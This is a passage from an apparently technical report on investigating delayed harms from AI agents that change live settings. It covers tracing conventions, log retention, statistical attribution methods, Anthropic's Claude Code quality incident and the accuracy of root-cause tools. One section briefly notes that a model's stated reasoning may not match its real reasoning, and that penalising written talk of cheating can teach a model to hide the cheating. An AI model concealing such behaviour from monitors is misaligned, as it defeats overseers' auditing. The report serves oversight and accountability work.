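OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI agents are the closest thing to a common format for these records, but they are still unfinished. According to Datadog's *Open Source Hub*, they moved to their own repository in June 2026. Holloran reports that everything in that repository still had the status "Development" on 4 December 2026, which means that field names can change.

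Name changes in records are a particular nuisance when tracing slow harms. OpenTelemetry tells makers of existing recording software to keep using the older names unless a user opts in to the new ones, so two services in the same company may label the same fact differently. A search for everything an agent has done since July may have to cover more than one set of names.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists a tool's name as a recommended field, but an operator has to switch on recording of the call's arguments and results, the model's instructions, its inputs and outputs, and the documents it retrieved. With the default settings, the retailer's trace would show that the agent ran a tool called, say, "update setting" on day 1 and that the call raised no error, but not which setting the agent changed or its old and new values.

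These defaults are reasonable because prompts are bulky and often contain personal data. For live systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text elsewhere, under separate access controls, and putting a reference to it on the span. As of April 2026, its guidance on a common way to write these references was still a "to do" note. Operators who do this should also check that both stores keep their contents for the same length of time, or the reference may outlast the text.

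Recording agents' actions is getting easier. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that in October Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began a public test of a feature that sends agents' traces to the monitoring tools its customers already use. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes tests in which agents write the recording code for AI frameworks and engineers review it.

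### Limits of an agent's log

The log will probably contain a reason for the edit, such as "the failures look momentary". Ezell and colleagues caution that the reasoning a model writes down is not always the reasoning that produced its action. They also cite evidence that penalising a model for writing about cheating can teach it to hide the behaviour. Kirgis and colleagues put more weight on written reasoning, because it often reveals an agent's intent before any action does. An investigator can take both points into account by treating the stated reason as a hypothesis and checking it against what the agent had read. If the agent had read a graph showing that failures had been rising for a week, then either it misread the graph or "momentary" was not the real reason. The reason hardly matters for the narrower question of whether the edit slowed checkout, because the database receives the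 same number of attempts either way.

Replaying the run exactly may be impossible. Ezell and colleagues note that reconstruction needs the same model version and running environment, and perhaps access to code or model internals that the provider does not normally share. According to OpenTelemetry, even a recorded random seed only makes the same answer more likely. By day 15 the original alert has cleared and the database holds different stock. An investigator can feed the agent saved tool results instead of live ones, but this works only until the agent makes a call that has no saved result because it was not made in the original run.

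Long runs are hard to read because an agent may take thousands of steps. Investigators who use software to read them need to check how accurate the software is. They also need some assurance that nobody has altered the log, which tamper-evident records such as Audita's are meant to provide.

Privacy limits what records a company can keep. Holloran says the outside firm storing a company's traces probably has looser access controls than the company's own database. Ezell and colleagues add that privacy rules and confidentiality agreements can prevent a company from keeping or sharing logs, and that uncertainty about liability discourages thorough documentation. An operator can avoid much of the conflict between privacy and record-keeping by storing the change entry separately from the transcript of the run. An entry such as "Retry limit raised from 2 to 4 by this agent for this engineer" contains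 no customer data, so the operator can keep it long after deleting the transcript.

### How long to keep the records

Let D be the number of days between an action and the harm, and I the number of days between the harm and the moment when someone secures the logs. A log that the company keeps for R days is of use only if

R ≥ D + I.

The retailer's slowdown comes 14 days after the edit. With logs kept for 30 days, the investigators have 16 days left to secure the log of the edit. If the failure had come 110 days after the edit, that log would have disappeared 80 days before anyone had a reason to look for it. Such delays do happen. Microsoft released its faulty update by the end of July, at least 104 days before the outage.

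Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the provider stored nothing by default. Operators should therefore keep their own copies, because the provider's may not exist when they need them.

Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending it if an investigation becomes necessary. This works for sudden incidents, but with a slow harm the initial period ends before anyone knows there is anything to investigate. Their other suggestion suits slow harms better: decide in advance to keep logs longer for agents in riskier settings, such as those that help with financial decisions or can make purchases from a user's account. An agent that can edit live settings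 seems to belong in this group too.

The retention period for a change entry should start when someone replaces the setting, not when the agent first writes it, because a setting such as a retry limit can do harm for as long as it is in force. Change entries take little storage, since a hundred a day at 2 kilobytes each come to 73 megabytes a year. Traces take far more. At 480 look-ups a second, a system makes about 41 million a day, and at 1 kilobyte each their traces would fill 41 gigabytes daily. It makes sense to keep every change entry for years and only a sample of traces. Transcripts of agents' runs fall in between, and a company could keep those of runs that made lasting changes and soon delete those of runs that only read data.

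### The retailer's minimal record

With invented reference numbers, the record that joins day 1 to day 15 could be as short as this:

| Day | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Change | C-4127: inventory service, retry limit, from 2 to 4, at 10:42 |
| 1 | Made by | Stock-alert agent, running copy 7, under its own account |
| 1 | On behalf of | Engineer on duty, inventory team, ticket 881 |
| 1 | Versions | Exact model that answered; prompt version 12 |
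| 1 | Read before acting | Alert on failed look-ups; retry guide, version 3 |
| 1 | Tool call and result | Update retry limit to 4; accepted |
| 1 | Agent's trace | Identifier of the agent's run |
| 15 | Order's trace | Checkout, inventory service, four database attempts |
| 15 | Setting in force | Retry limit 4, from change C-4127 |

An investigator would read the table from the bottom up, starting with the slow order. The order leads to the inventory service's span, which gives the setting in force and the number of the change behind it. The entry for that change gives the agent, the engineer and the run. The connection depends on the change number, C-4127, because it is the only item that appears on both days. A company short of storage could drop the prompt version and the reading list and still connect the edit to the order, but it would struggle to explain why the agent made the edit.

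The promotion that began on day 15 needs an entry in the same history, with a time and an owner. Otherwise the investigator may attribute the failure to the agent's change only because no other change was on record.

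## How can the agent's effect be separated from everything else that changed?

The change history shows that the agent's retry limit was in force on day 15, and that a promotion began the same morning. To separate their effects, the retailer has to estimate how long orders would have taken with the promotion but without the agent's change. It can base the estimate on the same service at another time, on a similar service at the same time, or on an experiment in which the change applies at randomly chosen places or times.

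With only one shop, engineers have little to compare. Suppose instead that the retailer sells in twenty countries, each with its own copy of the inventory service, and that the agent manages the settings in ten of them. On day 1, the agent raises the retry limit in all ten. Engineers later compare the service's average response time in the two weeks before day 1 with its average in the two weeks starting on day 15.

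### Before and after

In the ten countries with the agent, the average rose from 200 to 230 milliseconds. Some orders took two seconds longer on day 15, but the average includes quiet hours. A before-and-after comparison attributes all 30 milliseconds to the agent. It assumes that the average would otherwise have stayed at 200, which is hard to believe when a promotion was running.

Even without a promotion, one week usually differs from the next. *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (Spang, Hannan and colleagues, 2021), a study by Stanford and Netflix researchers, points to weekends, holidays and other teams' releases. The researchers also checked how often before-and-after comparisons mislead, using network data from a period when they had changed nothing. Wherever they split the days into "before" and "after", most of their measures appeared to have shifted, probably because weekend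 traffic differs from weekday traffic.

The average can also move when the service hasn't changed. *Lumos* (Pool, Beyrami and colleagues, 2020) describes a Microsoft tool that looks for two such causes, a different mix of users and lost monitoring data. At the retailer, a promotion might attract shoppers with larger baskets. Each order would then need more look-ups, so checkout would slow down even though each look-up took as long as before. The tool helped Microsoft's teams confirm hundreds of real changes and reject thousands of false alarms.

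### Interrupted time series

An interrupted time series improves on the simple comparison by taking account of the trend before the change. In the form given in *Choosing an analytic approach*, a guide to evaluating state policies, the model is essentially

Y = a + bt + cX + ds.

Y is the day's average response time, t is the number of days since the records began, X is 0 before the change and 1 after it, and s is the number of days since the change. The coefficient b measures the trend before the change, c measures any sudden jump, and d measures any change in the slope.

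If the retailer's response times had been rising by half a millisecond a day as its catalogue grew, that trend would account for 14 of the 30 milliseconds, because the midpoints of the two periods are 28 days apart. The remaining 16 milliseconds would still include the promotion's effect. The method assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else disturbed it. *A comparison of four quasi-experimental methods*, which examines a change in Irish hospital funding, warns that an interrupted time series without a comparison group can overestimate an effect for this reason.

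An investigator can manage a delay if they know roughly how long it lasts. *Natural Experiments*, a review of methods in public health, suggests leaving out data from the lag period or fitting a separate line to it. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, stress that researchers should first specify what kind of change they expect, which researchers often fail to do. That is feasible for a memory leak, which grows steadily, but close to impossible for a latent defect whose trigger nobody foresaw. At the retailer, the only break in the graph comes on day 15 and coincides with the promotion.

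Trying every day in the fortnight and keeping the one that fits best can mislead an investigator. *Methodological Considerations for Use of Routine Health Information System Data*, which deals with malaria programmes, cautions that testing many dates makes it more likely that something else explains the shift. More tests also make a false alarm by chance more likely. With fourteen independent tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%.

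### Difference-in-differences

The ten countries without the agent had the same promotion, so they give some idea of what would have happened without the retry change.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries with the agent | 200 ms | 230 ms | +30 ms |
| Countries without it | 190 ms | 205 ms | +15 ms |

Difference-in-differences subtracts the second change from the first:

(230 − 200) − (205 − 190) = 15 ms.

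The agent's countries were already 10 milliseconds slower before it acted, so comparing only the "after" figures would have overstated its effect as 25 milliseconds. Measuring each group's change from its own starting point removes that earlier difference. Subtracting the comparison group's change then removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally.

The estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that the agent's ten countries would also have slowed by 15 milliseconds without its change. Nobody can observe this, but the engineers can check whether the two groups moved together in earlier months. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) adds that the assumption is less credible when the choice of who gets the treatment is related to underlying trends. The two will often be related when agents are sent to deal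 with early trouble. If the retailer gave the agent the ten countries where database load was growing fastest, those countries would have slowed more anyway.

The groups being compared can differ in their surroundings as well as their trends. *RANalyzer* (2026), a study of mobile-network software, discusses comparing servers on the old version with servers on the new one at the same time. Radio conditions vary from place to place, so an analyst using this comparison can mistake the effects of a poor signal for effects of the new code.

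*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used difference-in-differences to compare 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. In the first month, the adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but this gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from automated code checks rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and both increases lasted. A one-month evaluation would have missed the fact that the extra speed was temporary.

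Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, applied the same method to 518 projects that accepted whole contributions written by agents. Warnings rose by about 18% and complexity by about 39%. But in projects that already used AI code editors, complexity was already significantly elevated two months before the first agent contribution. Either those projects were already changing differently or they had started using agents earlier than the records show. Agarwal and colleagues call such early differences concerning, but too isolated to show a clear breach of parallel trends. The direction of the effect therefore seems better supported than its exact size.

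Averages like these may not fit any particular project. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same data, comparing projects that kept written instructions for AI tools alongside their code with projects that did not. Among projects that had not previously used an AI editor, complexity rose by 27% in those with instructions and 53% in those without. Teams that write instructions may be more careful, so Denisov-Blanch and colleagues present the gap as a hypothesis to test.

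### When the comparison group slows down too

The retailer's 15-millisecond figure also depends on the assumption that the agent's change had no effect in the ten countries without it. That assumption is false if all twenty copies of the inventory service read the same stock database, because the extra attempts from the agent's countries lengthen the queue for every copy.

Say that this spillover accounts for 10 of the 15 milliseconds in the comparison countries, and the promotion for the other 5. Without the agent's change, its own countries would have gone from 200 to 205 milliseconds. They reached 230, so the true effect there was 25 milliseconds, and the estimate of 15 is too low by exactly the size of the spillover:

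estimate = effect where the agent runs − spillover where it does not.

*Difference-in-Differences Estimation with Spatial Spillovers* (2021) derives a more general version of this result. If all the harm passes through the database and slows both groups equally, the estimate is zero. Choosing the countries at random would not help, because spillover can also hide an effect in a randomised trial, as *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) shows. This is a serious weakness for attributing indirect harm, which usually spreads through shared databases, retries and redirected traffic.

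Spang and colleagues measured how much spillover can distort an experiment's results. Netflix had capped the data rate of its videos during the pandemic, and congestion had eased. But when the company capped only some of the sessions on a congested network, those sessions performed slightly worse than the rest. To find out why, the researchers used two similar links that carried Netflix traffic to the same internet provider. They capped 95% of sessions on one link and 5% on the other for five days. The experiment covered about 14 million sessions.

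Within each link, capped sessions had about 5% lower throughput (the speed at which data arrives) than uncapped ones. But capped sessions on the mostly capped link had 12% higher throughput than uncapped sessions on the other link, and the few uncapped sessions on the mostly capped link gained 16%. The cap had relieved congestion for everyone on the link, so comparing sessions within that link hid the benefit. Few operators could repeat this test, since Netflix has thousands of such links and only these two were suitable.

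Interference can also exaggerate an effect. Holtz and Aral (2020) warn in *Limiting Bias from Test-Control Interference in Online Marketplace Experiments* that it can inflate estimates by 100% in online marketplaces, where sellers compete for the same buyers. Interference can even make a harmful change look good. In a laboratory test by Spang and colleagues, ten applications shared a link, and those that opened two connections got twice the throughput of those that opened one. When all ten opened two connections, none was faster than before, and the share of data they had to resend had tripled. Retries may work in a similar way. A service that tries five times can get more than its share of a busy database's capacity, so the agent's countries might look healthier than the others while all twenty get slower.

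The best remedy is a comparison group that the change cannot reach. If three of the retailer's countries have their own stock database, engineers should compare the agent's countries with those three, provided that the two groups had similar trends before the change. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes isolation as often infeasible for recommendation systems, where two test groups influence each other by learning from the same data.

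### Staged rollouts and long-run holdouts

Companies usually release changes gradually, so users still on the old version can serve as a comparison group. In canary testing, a small random group of users gets the new version first, and engineers withdraw it if errors increase, for example. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) explains that these tests have to run on live traffic because some slowdowns appear only under real workloads. Engineers also want to check the results as they come in, but with an ordinary significance test, each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) develops tests that stay valid however often engineers check, and reports that companies such as Netflix use sequential tests when they release software.

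The retailer could randomize the order in which its countries get the agent, perhaps two countries a week for ten weeks. The countries still waiting would serve as the comparison group. Because the order is random, the engineers don't need to rely on parallel trends, but they do need to assume that nobody reacts in advance, a condition that *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs* (2021) calls no anticipation. A team would violate this condition if it stopped tuning its own settings because it expected the agent next week.

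Spang and colleagues point out that raising the agent's share in steps can also expose interference. If response times in the waiting countries worsen each time the agent takes on two more countries, it is probably slowing the waiting ones too. But each step is a before-and-after comparison, so a promotion in week six could produce the same pattern.

A ten-week rollout can reveal a harm that takes two weeks to develop, but only if the trigger occurs during the rollout. The trigger did not occur during Microsoft's staged release in July. Once a rollout is complete, no comparison group remains.

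A long-run holdout solves that last problem by leaving a small group without the change for months. When the promotion begins on day 15, a held-out country still has a retry limit of 2, so it can be compared with the others without anyone having to guess in advance how long the harm would take. This is the most dependable of the designs for delayed effects, but some customers miss the improvement and engineers have to maintain two versions. If the country is kept free of the agent altogether, rather than just the one edit, the comparison measures the total effect of everything the agent has done since the holdout began.

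A holdout doesn't remove interference between the groups either. When Netflix capped 95% of the sessions on one link, the uncapped 5% were in effect a holdout, but comparing the two groups still showed an effect in the wrong direction. Microsoft might have found the July defect quickly in November if it had kept a few servers on the older Windows code, unless traffic redirected from the failing servers had overwhelmed those too.

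### Switching the agent on and off

A switchback experiment alternates a whole system between two states, with the state for each period chosen at random. All twenty countries would have the same retry limit at any given time, so the two groups would no longer compete for the database. Outside events are also less likely to distort the result, because a promotion would have to start and stop in step with the random schedule to be mistaken for an effect of the retry limit.

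Spang and colleagues simulated a switchback experiment with their five days of Netflix data, as if they had alternated between the mostly capped and mostly uncapped links. For every measure, the switchback estimate's margin of error included the full experiment's result. A simulated before-and-after comparison was biased for three measures, including throughput.

The main difficulty is carryover, where one period affects the next. At the retailer, requests that pile up while the limit is 4 may still be waiting after it returns to 2. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) shows that, in its model, the error of a simple on–off comparison shrinks no faster than 1/∛T, where T is the length of the experiment. Halving the error therefore requires an experiment at least eight times as long, compared with four times if the error shrank as 1/√T. Discarding the data from a "burn-in"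 period after each switch reduces this problem considerably.

Longer periods also reduce carryover, but they leave fewer periods to compare, a trade-off that *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) treats as central. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) proposes a series of experiments to find how long carryover lasts. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (Liu and Zhong, 2026) offers one test for whether carryover continues beyond a chosen time and another, valid even with few periods, for the overall effect. Having few periods still limits what an experiment can show. With the agent on for three days and off for three, there are only 20 possible schedules, so even if every "on" day is slower than every "off" day, the chance of seeing that split by luck alone is 1 in 20.

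Switching off the retailer's agent does not undo its edits, so the limit stays at 4 and the "off" periods look just like the "on" periods. The operator has to either restore the old settings at every switch or leave the agent alone and alternate the setting instead.

Whether the method can detect a delayed harm depends on what caused the delay. The retry limit made no difference until the promotion, but from then on it affected every look-up immediately. During the promotion, engineers could switch the limit between 2 and 4 on a random hourly schedule and soon see the effect, as long as the database did not become stuck. This is a stronger test than setting the retries back once on day 16, because a coincidence is unlikely to keep matching a random schedule.

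If each switch restarts the service, however, daily switching will hide a memory leak just as weekly releases can, and the experiment will show no harm. For an effect that takes two weeks to build up, the retailer might use four-week periods and discard the first half of each, but that would yield only 13 data points a year. Wrong weights in the catalogue are even harder to test this way, because copies of them remain after every switch.

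### How much data is enough?

A well-designed comparison can still miss a small effect. Suppose that 1.0% of requests fail without the agent's change, and the engineers want to detect a rise to 1.1%. Writing p₁ and p₂ for the two rates, the number of requests needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. With these rates,

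n = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0109) / 0.001² ≈ 163,000,

or about 160,000 requests per group. Detecting a rise half as large would take roughly four times as many.

At 480 look-ups a second, the retailer would have enough requests for both groups in just over eleven minutes, but only if the requests were independent, as the formula assumes. Requests that follow a single decision by the agent are not independent, because they share the same retry limit, the same country's database and whatever else was happening there. A million more requests would give a more precise measure of how that country fared, but little evidence of whether the agent's decision was the reason.

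Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample size by

1 + (m − 1)k,

where m is the number of requests affected by each decision and k is the correlation between them. With 1,000 requests per decision and a correlation of only 0.01, the factor is 11. The engineers would then need about 1.8 million requests per group, from some 1,800 separate decisions. If the correlation is 1, each decision counts as a single observation, however many requests follow it.

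Careful studies allow for this kind of dependence. Spang and colleagues treated all sessions in the same hour as perfectly correlated, which greatly widened their margins of error. Agarwal and colleagues grouped their data by project instead of treating every month as independent. For the retailer, whose agent made one change in each of ten countries, the effective sample size is closer to twenty than to several million.

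### Anthropic's investigation of Claude Code

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained for weeks that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), published on 23 April, traced the complaints to three changes the company had made. In this case the agent itself deteriorated rather than harming another system, but the investigators faced the same problem of separating the effect of one change from the effects of others.

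| In effect (2026) | Change | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| 26 March to 10 April | Bug that repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| 16 to 20 April | Instruction to keep answers short | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The first change was a deliberate switch of the default effort level from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, and Anthropic's tests suggested that medium effort would be much faster and only slightly less capable. Users disagreed, and the company restored high effort as the default.

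The second began as a way to save money and time for users who returned to an old session. The program was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, after an hour of inactivity. A bug made it clear the reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

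The third change was an instruction for the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality.

Each change affected a different slice of traffic. Users who never left a session idle would have avoided the bug, and the new default would not have affected those who had already chosen an effort level. The periods also overlapped, so a comparison of the weeks before and after 7 April would have measured the improvement in the effort setting while the bug was still active. Anthropic reports that the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation, and that the complaints were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

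The company's own staff could not reproduce the problems at first. Two unrelated experiments made the reasoning bug harder to reproduce. One was an internal-only test of message queuing. The other changed how the program displayed the model's thinking, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the version that customers used. The engineers were in effect comparing customers with a group that differed from them in more than one way. The bug had already passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

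To investigate the short-answer instruction, engineers removed lines from the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives) and measured the effect of each, using a wider set of tests than before. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction. Engineers can give the same model the same tasks with and without one line, so they can observe the counterfactual much more directly than the retailer can. The 3% figure is still uncertain, because it comes from one test among several and Anthropic does not give the number of tasks or a margin of error. The drop in both models does make a fluke less likely. Anthropic also believes that the line caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, so removing it from a different prompt might have had less effect.

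InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* describes an audit by one user, Stella Laurenzo, who examined 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing straight away. The calls came from 6,852 session files, and calls within a session depend on one another, so the session count is a better guide to the strength of the evidence. The timing fits Anthropic's account, but an audit of this kind cannot show how much each of the three changes contributed to the shift.

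Anthropic has since promised to have more of its staff use the public version, to test every change to the system prompt on each model, and to keep measuring the effect of individual lines. It will also add a waiting period and a gradual rollout for changes that might make the model less capable. The waiting period should help with delayed effects, and the rollout will provide a comparison group.

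An earlier episode, in August and September 2025, also had three overlapping causes, but all in the infrastructure that runs the models. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, a routing error affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, on 31 August. A faulty server configuration corrupted some answers, and a latent bug in a compiler, which translates programs into instructions for the chips, affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), reports that one of the Sonnet 4 problems began on 5 August and that its impact grew from 29 August, more than three weeks later.

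## How accurate are automated tools at finding the source of a failure?

Anthropic's engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the reasoning bug in Claude Code. Two kinds of software can speed up such a search. A root-cause tool uses monitoring data to rank services by how likely they are to have started a failure. A transcript tool uses the log of an agent's run to identify the step where it went wrong. At the retailer, a root-cause tool might lead engineers from the slow checkout to the stock database, and a transcript tool might help them examine the agent's run on day 1. The best tools of both kinds do far better than guessing, but they are often wrong, and researchers have mostly tested them on easier problems than the retailer's.

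### How root-cause tools rank services

A typical root-cause tool first looks for anomalies by comparing each measurement, such as a service's response time or memory use, with its normal range. A common rule flags any value more than three standard deviations from the mean. If a database read takes 10 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1 millisecond, the rule flags a read that takes 14.

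On day 15 the database, the inventory service and checkout would all be anomalous, so the tool also needs a graph of which measurements affect which. It can take the graph from traces or learn it from the measurements, which is called causal discovery. The best-known method, the PC algorithm, starts with a link between every pair of measurements and removes a link if the two are unrelated once the others are held fixed. Suppose the database slows checkout only by slowing the inventory service. Database speed and checkout speed are then unrelated across moments when the inventory service is equally slow, so the algorithm removes the direct link between them.

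The direction of the remaining links is harder to find, and an investigator needs it to distinguish a cause from a symptom. The measurements would look the same whether delays spread from the database to checkout, from checkout to the database, or from the inventory service to both.

Once the tool has a graph, it ranks the candidates. Some tools move upstream from the failing service until they reach an anomaly with no other anomaly further upstream. Others take a random walk through the graph and put the most visited service first, or use PageRank, which ranks a service higher when many other important services link to it.

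Some tools need no graph. NSigma ranks measurements by how many standard deviations they moved after the failure began. BARO does much the same but uses the median and the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the values), which a few extreme values hardly affect.

The largest anomaly is not always the cause, however. Pham (2026), in *Graph-Free Root Cause Analysis*, considers a service that calls another several times in a row. Suppose the inventory service reads the database four times for each look-up, and every read becomes slower by Δ. The look-up becomes slower by 4Δ. If the reads vary independently with standard deviation σ, the look-up's standard deviation is only √4 × σ = 2σ, because some of the random variation cancels out. The anomaly scores are then

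database: Δ/σ

inventory service: 4Δ/2σ = 2Δ/σ.

The inventory service looks twice as abnormal as the database that slowed it down.

Pham's remedy, a method called CIE, separates measurements visible to other services, such as response times and errors, from internal ones, such as processor and memory use. A service that is only waiting for a slow database should have normal internal measurements, so CIE looks for services where both kinds are abnormal. In a test with 735 injected faults, it ranked the faulty service first in 68% of cases, averaged over 11 types of fault. This was a relative improvement of 21% over the best of twelve rival methods.

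CIE's assumption often fails, though. In about a third of the test cases, the internal measurements did not distinguish the faulty service from the others, and Pham notes that retries can also break the assumption. At the retailer, retries would raise the database's processor use, so CIE would probably rank the database first, even though the setting that added the load belongs to the inventory service.

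### Tests on demonstration systems

*Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (Pham, 2026), a doctoral thesis from June, contains the broadest comparison, covering nine causal discovery methods and twenty-one root-cause methods. The data came from artificial networks of 10 or 50 measurements and from three demonstration applications. Sock Shop and Online Boutique are small online shops with 12 to 15 services each, and Train Ticket is a simulated booking system with 64. Pham ran the applications with up to 200 simulated users and injected faults such as processor overload, memory leaks and lost network packets.

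Causal discovery did poorly even on the artificial networks, where the true graph was known. Pham scored each method's graph from 0 to 1 by how many of the true links it included and how many of its links were true. No method scored above 0.54 with its default settings, and scores fell as the networks grew. All nine methods had trouble identifying the direction of the links.

For the root-cause methods, Pham reports a measure called Avg@5. Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the true source comes first in the ranking, top-3 accuracy is the share in which it is among the first three, and so on. Avg@5 is the mean of the top-1 to top-5 accuracies. It can flatter a method considerably. In one set of processor faults in Sock Shop, BARO never ranked the faulty service first but always ranked it second. Its Avg@5 was therefore

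(0 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/5 = 0.80.

Methods of this kind compare measurements from before and after the failure, so they need its start time. Pham tested them with the exact time and with a time one minute too late. The table gives the average Avg@5 over five types of fault in Train Ticket.

| Method | Exact time | One minute late |
|---|---|---|
| BARO (no graph, uses medians) | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| NSigma (no graph, uses means) | 0.79 | 0.05 |
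| CIRCA (tests each measurement against its causes in a graph) | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| RCD (learns small graphs from subsets of measurements) | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Random choice | 0.07 | 0.07 |

A one-minute error in the stated start time of a failure made NSigma and CIRCA no better than chance. When the stated time is late, these tools treat the first minute of the failure as normal behaviour. The extreme values from that minute shift the mean and inflate the standard deviation, so the rest of the failure no longer stands out. BARO uses medians, which largely avoid this problem. In a slow failure, the start may be uncertain by hours or days, so this sensitivity to timing is a serious weakness.

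Most methods that combined a standard causal discovery algorithm with PageRank or a random walk did little or no better than chance across the test systems. Many methods were also slow on large systems. CIRCA took more than an hour per case on Train Ticket, while NSigma and BARO took about a hundredth of a second.

Scores on artificial data poorly predicted scores on the applications. RCD scored 0.89 on small networks made with a data generator from its own designers, but 0.28 on networks of the same size made with the generator from CIRCA's designers. CausalRCA, another graph-based method, scored 0.10 or less on all the artificial networks, but 0.97 on processor faults in Online Boutique. The way the generators simulate faults may partly explain these differences. RCD's designers simulate a fault by changing the probabilities of a measurement's values, whereas real faults often show up as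 high processor use or a drop in load.

The demonstration applications also differ from a real business, which may matter just as much. Their customers are simulated, and researchers chose and placed the fault in each case. On a newer set of Train Ticket faults, BARO's top-1 accuracy was 67% and its top-3 accuracy was 82%. These scores are useful for a tool that suggests where to look, but they do not measure how accurate it would be in a company with hundreds of services and several changes in progress.

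### An audit of the rankings

Pham designed BARO and also helped build RCAEval, the collection of faults on which it did so well, so an independent check is valuable. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, ran 16 methods on RCAEval and two other public benchmarks, covering 11 systems or traffic scenarios in the main analysis. They confirmed that, on all three applications in RCAEval's first release, BARO did better than the other published methods they ran.

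On the second release, BARO's top-1 accuracy fell from 74% to 14% on Online Boutique and from 85% to 7% on Sock Shop. The new data included disk activity for every service. BARO ranked the database's disk activity first in 158 of 180 cases, whatever the fault. The faulty service was still among its first three candidates in 88% of cases on Online Boutique and 96% on Sock Shop.

Hu and colleagues also found that a leaderboard's average over several systems can hide which tool does better on each one. In RCAEval's first release, RCD led CausalRCA by 3 percentage points on average, but it led by 21 points on Sock Shop and trailed by 8 on Online Boutique and 5 on Train Ticket. They then compared the size of each lead with how much it varied between systems (its standard deviation). Of the 15 leads that were larger than this variation, 14 held on every system, while 6 of the 8 that were smaller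 reversed on at least one.

Several errors in the benchmark software changed the results without producing any warning:

- RCAEval's software read a different table of measurements from the one its documentation described. Switching tables cut BARO's accuracy on Sock Shop from 85% to 20% and reversed the order of CIRCA and RCD on two applications.
- A newer version of a software library lacked a function that CausalRCA needed. The program hid the error and returned the measurements in the order of the input file, as though this were a ranking.
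- A repeated column heading in 50 input files had the same effect on CIRCA. Removing it raised CIRCA's accuracy on Online Boutique from 43% to 67%.

A tool's reported accuracy can be misleading if some cases are left out. Pham's thesis reports a top-1 accuracy of 66% on Train Ticket for TraceRCA, a trace-based method. The audit reproduced the published results only when it excluded the 17 of 90 cases in which the program had crashed. Counting those cases as failures lowers TraceRCA's accuracy to 53%.

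A simple rule averaged 82% accuracy on RCAEval's second release, against 66% for the best published method. The rule flags measurements that rise far above their earlier level and ranks services by the largest relative increase. On OpenRCA, a benchmark that gives partial credit for naming the faulty component, the reason or the time, every method scored between 4% and 24%. The audit had to adapt the methods to OpenRCA's questions, which may have lowered their scores. Still, an operator should test any root-cause tool on past incidents from the company's own systems and compare it with a simple threshold rule.

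### Which step is decisive?

Researchers testing transcript tools first have to decide what counts as the right answer. The definition given earlier from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* allows for both the point where an error enters and a missed chance to stop it. Benchmarks tend to emphasise one or the other.

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest one that introduces an error which contributes to the failure and remains uncorrected at the end. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead defines it as the earliest point from which every continuation would fail. If a later agent has the job of catching the error, the run can still recover until that agent misses it.

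The two definitions can select different steps. Suppose the retailer asks a team of agents to set the retry limit to the highest value its internal guide allows, which is 3.

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reader | Opens the guide |
| 2 | Reader | Reports that the guide allows 4 retries |
| 3 | Planner | Drafts a change from 2 to 4 |
| 4 | Checker | Approves the draft without comparing it with the guide |
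| 5 | Writer | Sets the limit to 4 and closes the task |

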